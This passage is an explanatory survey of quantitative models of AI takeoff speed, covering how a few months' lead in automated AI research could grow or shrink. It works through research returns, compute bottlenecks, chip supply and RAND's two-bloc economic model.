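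The effect of new chips on a lead depends on who gets them. If both laboratories' compute grows at the same rate, the lag shrinks, as it does with any gain that reaches both sides on the same date. If only the leader can buy more chips, its speed ratio rises and the lag grows faster than in the simulated run.

### Changing the inputs

A larger initial speed-up gives the leader a bigger but shorter-lived advantage. If automation doubles the pace of software progress, the gap between the leader and a follower six months behind peaks at about 4.5 doublings around month 12. If automation makes progress 32 times as fast, the gap reaches 26 doublings in month 6 but falls to two by month 12.

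Raising r has a similar effect. With r at 2 and the other inputs unchanged, the leader completes almost 29 of the 33 doublings before the follower automates its research. Six months later the gap is down to three doublings, because the leader has run out of improvements. With r at 0.8, progress slows from the first doubling, yet the gap still peaks at 10.5 doublings and is about four at month 12. So a months-long lead can become a very large gap even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, provided automation starts with a big jump.

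The ceiling is very uncertain, but it has a fairly small effect on the peak gap. With r back at 1.2, the gap peaks at about 14 doublings if the ceiling is six factors of ten away and 18 if it is sixteen away. With no ceiling, the gap in month 6 would be about 23 doublings. The ceiling matters more by month 12, when the gap is about three doublings with the near ceiling and ten with the far one. With no ceiling, the leader's software has gone to infinity by then.

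Davidson found a similar pattern when he reran the full simulation with a much higher limit on gains beyond the brain. The chance of three years of progress within one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose from around 15 percent to around 25 percent. If the limit is much higher, a large gap would therefore probably last longer, and it would be less certain that the follower would catch up at all.

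The paper's conversions between years and doublings aren't quite consistent, which makes its ceiling hard to place on the table's scale. At four doublings per year of progress, the rate given in one of the paper's notes, the most distant ceiling of sixteen years would be 64 doublings away. But at the software pace the paper assumes, ten years of total progress would take 80 doublings, and 18 percent of its simulations got that far. The 33 doublings in the run are a round, illustrative figure within a very wide range.

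If Erdil and Barnett are right that the explosion would end after a tenfold improvement, the lead would grow much less. A leader that made its first 3.3 doublings at the fast pace and then returned to one every three months would be about five doublings ahead of a follower that was six months behind. That is more than twice the initial gap, but it equals only about 15 months of ordinary software progress.

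### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulation begins before AI research is fully automated and has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a leading laboratory's coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, which can lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at almost every mental task.

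Treating coding and taste separately helps account for the compute bottleneck. Faster coding lets a laboratory set up experiments more quickly, but it soon has more experiments ready than it has compute to run. After that, faster coding adds little, while better taste still helps because the laboratory learns more from each experiment. The third stage therefore depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

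The AI Futures Project tests whether progress would sustain itself by measuring how long it takes to double the research speed-up that AI provides. In its model's median case, with compute fixed and only taste improving, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of its simulations, whereas about 60 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations start with r above 1. The two conditions are not identical, but the AI Futures Project is clearly less confident than Davidson and Houlden that progress would sustain itself.

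Its result can be translated roughly into Davidson and Houlden's model, in which each doubling of the speed-up takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings that take 20 percent longer each time correspond to an r of about 0.8. In the group's earlier model, made for the AI 2027 scenario, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so r was about 2. With the other inputs unchanged, switching from the old model to the new one would lower the peak for a six-month lead from 29 doublings to 10.5. The group revised its model mainly because of new estimates of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which it based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other tasks.

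The newer model includes growth in compute, which the translation leaves out, so progress can continue even when better taste alone cannot sustain it. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, chose, 26 percent of simulations go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and 43 percent in less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model omits AI's help with designing and making chips.

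More than half of those simulations thus take at least three years, so a six-month lead at the start is at most a sixth of the process. The follower would automate its own coding long before the leader reached superintelligence, and compute would have years to affect the outcome. In the fastest simulations, the leader could be close to the end before the follower had automated its coding. The model assigns substantial probability to both slow and fast outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether six months is a long or a short lead.

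Kokotajlo, another co-author, considers this the best model of its kind but trusts it less for how fast a takeoff would be than for when one might begin. In December 2025, he expected little new evidence about the speed within a year, and thought that disagreements about how to build such models mattered more than particular input values. One such disagreement is about how to model research taste. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into extra researchers, while the AI Futures Project finds it more natural to measure the quality of research choices directly.

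In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the model. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to expect AI's research taste to improve somewhat faster, which points towards a faster takeoff. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks whose answers can be checked. The other main change was to simulate the training run that a laboratory needs before it can benefit from better software. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also said that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

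Davidson and Houlden had tried a simpler version of the training constraint. They assumed that each time the pace of progress doubles, the laboratory must also halve the length of its training runs, and that this uses up one extra doubling of software. The results hardly changed. But this version assumes that a laboratory can keep shortening its runs as fast as it needs to. If it can't, and software doubles every ten days, the laboratory can't use each doubling as it arrives, because its AI researchers are still running on old software.

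In the two-laboratory simulation, the same inputs would give the leader about 10 doublings in the first six months, instead of 16, if its AI researchers improved only when a three-month training run finished. A six-month lead would then amount to two training runs, and shortening those runs with more chips or better methods would widen the gap.

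## Simulations that add chips, investment and two rival blocs

Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds the stock of chips fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for a takeoff that lasts years. Over years, companies buy more chips, engineers improve them, and investors put in more money as AI earns more. Davidson modelled all three in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cunningham and colleagues count the report among the founding works on the economics of self-improving AI. Its model tracks only the largest training run and leaves out any trailing competitor, but the results show how much progress a lead of a few months would represent at each stage of the takeoff.

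### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. The time is calculated by dividing the distance between the two levels of AI by the speed of progress from one to the other.

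The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the better AI. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10^36 computing operations with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do a fifth of them would take 10^32. The distance is then four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from data on human brain size and IQ gives only about two, but he calls that extrapolation heroic.

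The speed depends on how efficient the software is, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much is spent on the largest training run. Davidson expects investment to jump once companies and governments realise what AI could earn. He guesses that from then on, the world's spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest training run's share of those chips triples every year until it reaches a limit. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of chip performance per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. With these inputs and no help from AI, crossing the gap takes about 12 years.

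AI shortens this by doing part of the research. If AI can do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the human half then limits total output, and Davidson puts the maximum at eight times the original. The supply of compute for experiments limits software research further. With these effects included, the best-guess crossing takes about five years.

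Davidson also ran the model with inputs drawn at random from ranges. The median crossing took 2.9 years, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone rerun the model with other inputs.

### A lead while chips keep improving

The simulations also give the doubling times of software efficiency and chip performance per dollar in the years before full automation of cognitive work. Dividing six months by each doubling time gives the size of a six-month lead in doublings.

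| Years before full automation | Software doubles in | Chip performance per dollar doubles in | Six-month lead, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 4.2 |

So a six-month lead is worth more than ten times as much one year before full automation as ten years before it. Nearly all of that increase comes in the last two years. The figures are rough because Davidson took the median of each quantity separately, and they leave out growth in spending.

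As in the software-only simulation, new chips shorten a lead if both sides can buy them and lengthen it if only the leader can. Suppose that, a year before full automation, the leader has six months of private software progress and both sides can buy new chips on the same day. The leader is then 2.5 doublings ahead, all from software. It is gaining more than eight doublings a year from software and chips together, so it was at the follower's current level less than four months ago. If the follower can't buy any new chips, the leader pulls ahead by another 1.7 doublings every six months from better hardware alone.

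The longer process also gives the follower more time to respond. In the model, AI research and chip design take a median of 4.3 years to go from 20 to 100 percent automated, about nine times as long as a six-month lead. Davidson expected the next stage to be much shorter. He thought that software would first double within a month of full automation, and that AI would far surpass people in less than a year unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

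### What has happened to the 2023 numbers

Software has improved much faster than Davidson assumed. He used a doubling time of 2.5 years, which would have produced about a sevenfold gain between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain was 700-fold for a model at GPT-2's level, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Davidson knew that algorithms in particular fields were doubling in efficiency every year or two, but he deliberately assumed slower progress towards AI that can do everything.

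Investment has also grown faster than expected. Davidson guessed that spending on AI chips would double every three years even after investors saw the technology's potential. But by March 2025, the AI chip revenue of Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, had been doubling about every 12 months, according to Davidson and colleagues.

The result depends most on the training requirement, which nobody has measured. With a median requirement of 10^36 operations, the median date for full automation was 2043. Davidson also ran a version with a median of about 10^31, which moved the date to late 2033 and shortened the median crossing time to 1.7 years. A six-month lead would then cover almost a third of that time.

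Later work has replaced parts of the model as well as its inputs. Davidson set investment growth using assumptions he called "hacky", because companies in the model don't weigh costs against returns. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, makes investment respond to AI progress and includes the cost of expanding quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also build on a 2026 theory by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more AI research. These changes are useful for studying a lead because the leader could use revenue from AI to buy chips faster than the follower.

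### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson and colleagues estimate how likely each of their three feedback loops is to produce accelerating progress by itself, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. They call the numbers very rough, and they leave regulation and war out of the odds.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth, in factors of ten |
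|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 5 |

The loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. Returns to software research are uncertain, whereas returns to chip research have historically been very high. In chip production, high returns follow almost automatically if robots can build robots and factories, because doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. Scarce raw materials could limit this growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. With all three loops running, the authors put the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent.

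They expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can produce the training data themselves and observe their own researchers. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and the experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI to progress.

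This order favours the United States, which has most of the AI chips and leading developers. A rival with good factories gets no benefit from them in the few months a software explosion might take. If progress depends on better chips, the leader also needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies hold essential parts of the supply chain, so these countries gain some influence over the pace.

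If progress depends on many more chips, the advantage moves to countries that can expand their industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues name China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia, citing permissive regulation as well as industrial strength. Authoritarian governments might also be able to keep savings rates higher, leaving more for investment.

A head start of several months matters little in a process whose steps take years. For example, suppose the leader's stock of robots and factories doubles every 18 months. The follower starts a year later with as much as the leader started with, but its stock doubles every 12 months. The follower overtakes the leader two years after starting. These growth rates are invented, but at any rates a difference in building speed keeps adding up and can eventually outweigh the fixed advantage of an early start.

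Delays also matter because, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, progress can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. If each round always takes three months, progress can be extremely fast but stays finite at every date, however large the improvements become. For rounds that include building new factories to keep getting shorter, AI would need to find much quicker ways of building them. Davidson and colleagues think this may be possible and point to fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so their total brain tissue, in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

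They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the first, software and chip research aren't enough, and progress accelerates only slowly as industry expands. In the second, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, leaving a slower race to build industrial capacity. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months and speeds up everything that follows. In the second scenario, a months-long lead would give the United States a large advantage for a short time. China's industrial strength would then start to matter, unless the United States had used its advantage to speed up its own construction.

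### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's model, written for the research organisation RAND, tracks three gaps between two economies. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is at economic work. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses it, and the hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the other economy's, so 0 means the two are equal and 1 means the leader's level is about 2.7 times as high.

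The gaps change according to three equations:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person, and λ and β have different meanings than in the growth equation for software. Sytsma draws each input at random, with every value in its range equally likely.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
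| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
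| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, so a wider gap grows faster. Sytsma treats a positive λx as the mark of an intelligence explosion. With no other forces, the ratio between the two sides' technology then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which Ord places between ordinary exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

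Sytsma runs the model with two speeds of ordinary investment. With fast capital, investment in buildings and machines quickly follows productivity, so gains in technology and deployment turn fully into income. With slow capital, that adjustment takes years. In both versions, AI can completely replace human labour and stays under its owners' control.

### When a gap keeps growing

The temporary advantages eventually fade, and from then on the gaps either shrink or grow by themselves. If hardware is plentiful, they grow when

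λx + λz > 0 or β·ρ > λx·λz

The sum is positive when self-improving technology outweighs the tendency of deployment gaps to close. Under the product condition, a gap can grow even without an intelligence explosion. The leader learns from wider use how to improve its AI, and better AI leads to wider use. This loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, can widen the gap faster than the follower's copying narrows it.

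If hardware is scarce, a different loop takes over, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. When λx is negative, the gaps grow if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

In one of Sytsma's examples, all three gaps would halve every three and a half years if left alone. But β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, and the leader pulls away. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It may protect the lead if the leader earns more and can outbid or outbuild its rival. Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't stop it when hardware is plentiful.

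### Head starts of 3 to 24 months

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed. The "100-fold" column counts runs in which the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's. If the two start equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows, below 100-fold | 100-fold |
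|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start has no visible effect on whether the gap closes, because φ, ξ and ψ don't appear in the equations' conditions for growth. A longer head start does make the starting gap larger, so more of the growing gaps reach 100-fold in time. With only 500 runs in each row, differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

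In Sytsma's model, a six-month head start means that outside advantages push the leader forward for six months and then fade, so it is also different from a six-month lag. If φ is 0.5, the push alone improves the leader's technology by about 28 percent over those six months. The same head start can therefore mean a large or a small lead, depending on the parameter values drawn.

Sytsma classes the runs in the middle column as decisive economic advantages because their gaps would keep growing. But after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's, which few people would call decisive. On a looser reading of the table, around half of the runs end in extreme dominance, and in the other half the two sides stay fairly close for two decades.

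### How much depends on one input

Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 (96 percent) have a positive λx. They take about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 runs reach it through the loop between income and hardware. Only two do so through the development flywheel, because a growing deployment gap usually soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

Self-improving AI looks like the dominant cause largely because of the ranges chosen. With λx drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, 62.5 percent of the draws are positive. About 78 percent of those runs reach 100-fold, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If a positive λx had only a one-in-five chance, about 20 percent of runs would reach a 100-fold gap, instead of the 51 percent that Sytsma finds. The self-improving label also covers runs with a λx of only 0.01, at which the technology gap would take about 70 years to double by itself,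 and Sytsma acknowledges that other loops may contribute to the runs it covers.

The stable share of about 20 percent seems to have the same origin. λx is negative in 37.5 percent of the draws. With the other inputs drawn from their ranges, slightly more than half of those draws avoid growing gaps when hardware is scarce, which is about a fifth of all draws. The figure therefore reflects how wide Sytsma made each range and shouldn't be read as a 20 percent chance that a real lead would fade. Sytsma says that the ranges for β and ρ have no empirical precedent and that the results aren't forecasts.

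A more specific problem is that the top of the range for λx depends on how much automation is assumed to speed up software research. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of that speed-up. If software efficiency doubles every six months, its natural logarithm grows by about 1.4 a year. If automation makes progress four times as fast, the leader gains an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which leaves 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. Across the three- to sixfold range of speed-ups that Sytsma cites, the same calculation gives values from 0.35 to 0.88.

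This 0.5 is the difference between the two sides' growth rates, so it should add 0.5 a year to the gap, whatever the gap's size. But the equation's λx term multiplies 0.5 by the gap, x. The two amounts match only when x is 1, which means the leader is 2.7 times ahead. At a lead of about 10 percent, the equation adds 0.05 a year, a tenth of what the derivation implies. At a 150-fold lead, it adds 2.5 a year, five times what the derivation implies. The model therefore probably understates how fast a small lead would grow in the first months and overstates how fast a huge one would grow later.

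A second mismatch matters more for a lead of a few months. The derivation assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but a follower six months behind would do the same six months later. An extra growth rate of 0.5 per year over those six months would make the leader about 28 percent better, after which the follower would get the same speed-up. In the simulation, however, λx stays positive for all 20 years. That would make sense if the follower could never automate its research, or if better AI kept giving the leader advantages it could keep secret, but neither follows from the estimate.

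The model also has no software ceiling. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a large but finite size, much as it does with the leakage formula. The simulations assume that outside advantages are never negative, so the leader starts every run level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. They don't cover a leader that has better models but faces a follower that builds factories faster or uses AI more widely, although that may describe the United States and China more realistically.

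### Can the follower intervene late?

Sytsma took the runs in which the income gap reached 100-fold and reran them from the moment it first passed fivefold, with the follower keeping one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and ability to turn income into more hardware. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

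| Policy | Strength | Runs with positive λx | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When λx is positive, even strong denial usually fails, and a failed attempt delays the 100-fold gap by only about 1.3 years. If the follower starts earlier, strong denial works about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, and that a follower who waits for proof may act too late. In the runs where λx is not positive, strong denial nearly always works, even after the gap has reached fivefold, though there are only about 80 such runs.

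How well denial works depends on how much Sytsma lets it lower λx, which is 0.04 in the medium version and 0.06 in the strong version. Positive values of λx range up to 0.5, so strong denial can turn λx negative in only about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that cut the leader off from most of its new chips might do much more. But it isn't clear how a follower would impose one on the country that leads in AI, and at present the United States restricts China's access to chips, not the reverse.

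### Income over decades and capability over months

The main outcome in Sytsma's RAND results is an income gap that usually takes a decade to reach 100-fold, after AI has spread through the economy and paid for more hardware. The 46 percent figure for a three-month lead is therefore not the chance that a lead in AI capability becomes permanent. A capability gap could grow and shrink again before much of it affected national income. In the software-only run with a six-month lead, the gap grew and shrank within 19 months. In Sytsma's model, even the highest value of λx takes 1.4 years to double the technology gap by itself.

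A brief surge in capability pushes the leader ahead for some months and then fades, so it can be treated as part of the head start. This connects the two approaches and makes the runs without a positive λx the relevant ones. Only about one in 18 of these runs reaches a 100-fold income gap, even though they include head starts of up to two years. So in Sytsma's model, deployment and investment alone rarely turn a temporary lead into extreme economic dominance. That usually requires AI progress that reinforces itself for years while the follower remains unable to do the same.

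## Statistical estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks

The simulations depend heavily on the returns to research (r) and on how easily research labour can replace compute. Both are uncertain, and researchers have tried to estimate them from the history of AI research.

### Estimating r from past research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold at r = 1 with an imaginary laboratory. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, r is about 0.6. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, r is about 1.7. The second doubling then takes a month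 and a half and the third just over a month, and the equation gives infinite efficiency in month 8.

When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r is about 4. They have little confidence in this estimate because programmers and graduates are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

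Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have made more careful estimates for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. Epoch measured research effort there by the number of researchers, and its 90 percent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

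Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. The figure for image recognition covers only training efficiency. Other improvements, such as better fine-tuning or methods that let a model think faster, multiply its effect, and Eth and Davidson think these could as much as double r. New capabilities could plausibly double it again, since a smarter AI researcher is worth more than one that merely takes less compute to run. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and automated researchers in a software-only explosion would not.

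Each of these adjustments is large enough to move r across 1, and nobody has measured any of them. The estimates therefore show that self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but they are a weak basis for judging how likely it is.

### How fast software has really improved

The growth rate of software efficiency is uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates for language models. These estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

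The estimate of r depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. If inputs tripled but efficiency rose tenfold, r would be about 2.1. Ho's full range of efficiency growth rates would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. Ho adds that software progress may have sped up recently. If so, a recent growth rate would not match older figures for research effort.

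The statistics also have problems. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Some of the measured progress may also reflect how fast followers can catch up more than how fast leaders can advance. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data produced by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT while using 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of ability, but only after someone has trained the stronger model. Estimates that include distilled models therefore partly measure catch-up.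 Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

### Researchers and compute grew together

The main problem in estimating research returns is that research staff and chips have grown steadily together, so even perfect figures for software efficiency wouldn't show how much of the progress came from each. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. In an intelligence explosion on fixed chips, research labor would for the first time grow while the number of chips did not.

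In the growth equation from the earlier sections, r with fixed chips equals the total returns to research multiplied by labour's weight in the research input. If the total returns are 1 and labour's weight is a half, r is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share reflects labour's weight, total returns of 1 give an r of 0.33, and the total returns would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson's reduction from 1–4 to 0.5–2 amounts to giving labour a weight of a half.

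The supply of easy ideas may also have depended on new chips. Each increase in compute let researchers try methods at a scale where nobody had worked before, and Eth and Davidson suggest that they may have been finding the easiest ideas at each new scale. If so, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster with fixed chips than the historical record implies.

Measuring research effort by the number of researchers at AI laboratories creates other errors. This count leaves out researchers at universities and in other fields whose ideas the laboratories use. If that outside research grew more slowly than the laboratories did, total effort grew more slowly than their headcount, and the true r is higher than estimated. If the average researcher became more skilled, effort grew faster than headcount, and the true r is lower.

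### What the range of r means for a lead

Suppose two laboratories are identical except that one has a six-month lead. Suppose also that software doubles every six months before automation, so the lead is worth one doubling, and that the first doubling after automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The gap grows to 3.8 doublings by month 6, when the follower automates its own research, and returns to one doubling by about month 20. If r is 0.5, the gap peaks at 2.8 doublings and returns to one by month 11.

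If r is high enough, the leader's software can reach its ceiling before the follower starts. A leader with a six-month head start would manage this if r stayed constant at any value above about 1.36, because software in the equation would then grow to infinity within six months. With a three-month head start, r would have to be above 2.4, and with a twelve-month head start, above 1.14.

Epoch's range of r for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, covers nearly all of these cases. At 0.8, a six-month lead grows for a few months and then shrinks. At 2.4, a three-month lead is almost enough for the leader to finish first. These thresholds are too low, because in practice r would fall as software approached its ceiling. Better estimates of r would still narrow the possible outcomes more than better estimates of today's lag in months.

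### A small example of a compute bottleneck

The value of r also depends on whether extra researchers are useful without extra chips. Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers and enough compute to test ten ideas a week adds AI systems equal to another 990 researchers. If every idea needs a full test, the laboratory still tests ten ideas a week, and nearly all the new labour is wasted. If the AI researchers can reject most bad ideas by reasoning or with very small tests, the ten full tests go to much better ideas and progress speeds up.

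The elasticity of substitution measures where a laboratory falls between these extremes. The table shows how much total research input grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
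| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, compute eventually limits how fast software improves, however much labour the laboratory adds, but that limit can be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an elasticity of 0.83, at which unlimited numbers of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If parallel work is less productive, as in the two-laboratory simulation with λ at 0.6, the limit is about eightfold, and software that doubled every six months would double about every three weeks. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a burst of progress that turns a six-month lead into a large gap.

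### Two answers from the same laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily substitute compute for employees will buy much more compute per employee, which indicates a high elasticity. If the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, this ratio will hardly change.

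The baseline model uses labour and raw compute as the research inputs. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, which means that laboratories can easily replace compute with labour. The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This lowers the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that more researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

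An example with invented numbers shows how accounting for larger models can reverse the answer. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee. A tenfold change in the relative price has produced a hundredfold change in the mix, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest models have also become 100 times as big. An experiment at that size now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet laboratories still run as many experiments per employee as before, so the elasticity is 0.

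The choice between the models thus depends on whether experiments must grow with the AI models they are meant to improve. If an experiment the size of one from 2018 would still be as informative today, raw compute is the right measure, and laboratories can now run far more useful experiments. Otherwise, most of the new compute has gone into making each experiment larger.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. They have better data for the baseline model. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the statistical model should have left the elasticity roughly unchanged, and it didn't.

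The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute, which no laboratory publishes regularly. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, even though the second model is meant to study that number. They warn that the second model's estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

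Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure from Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year. But if experiments took a growing share of compute, the second model would miss the growth in the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

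### Whether small experiments are enough

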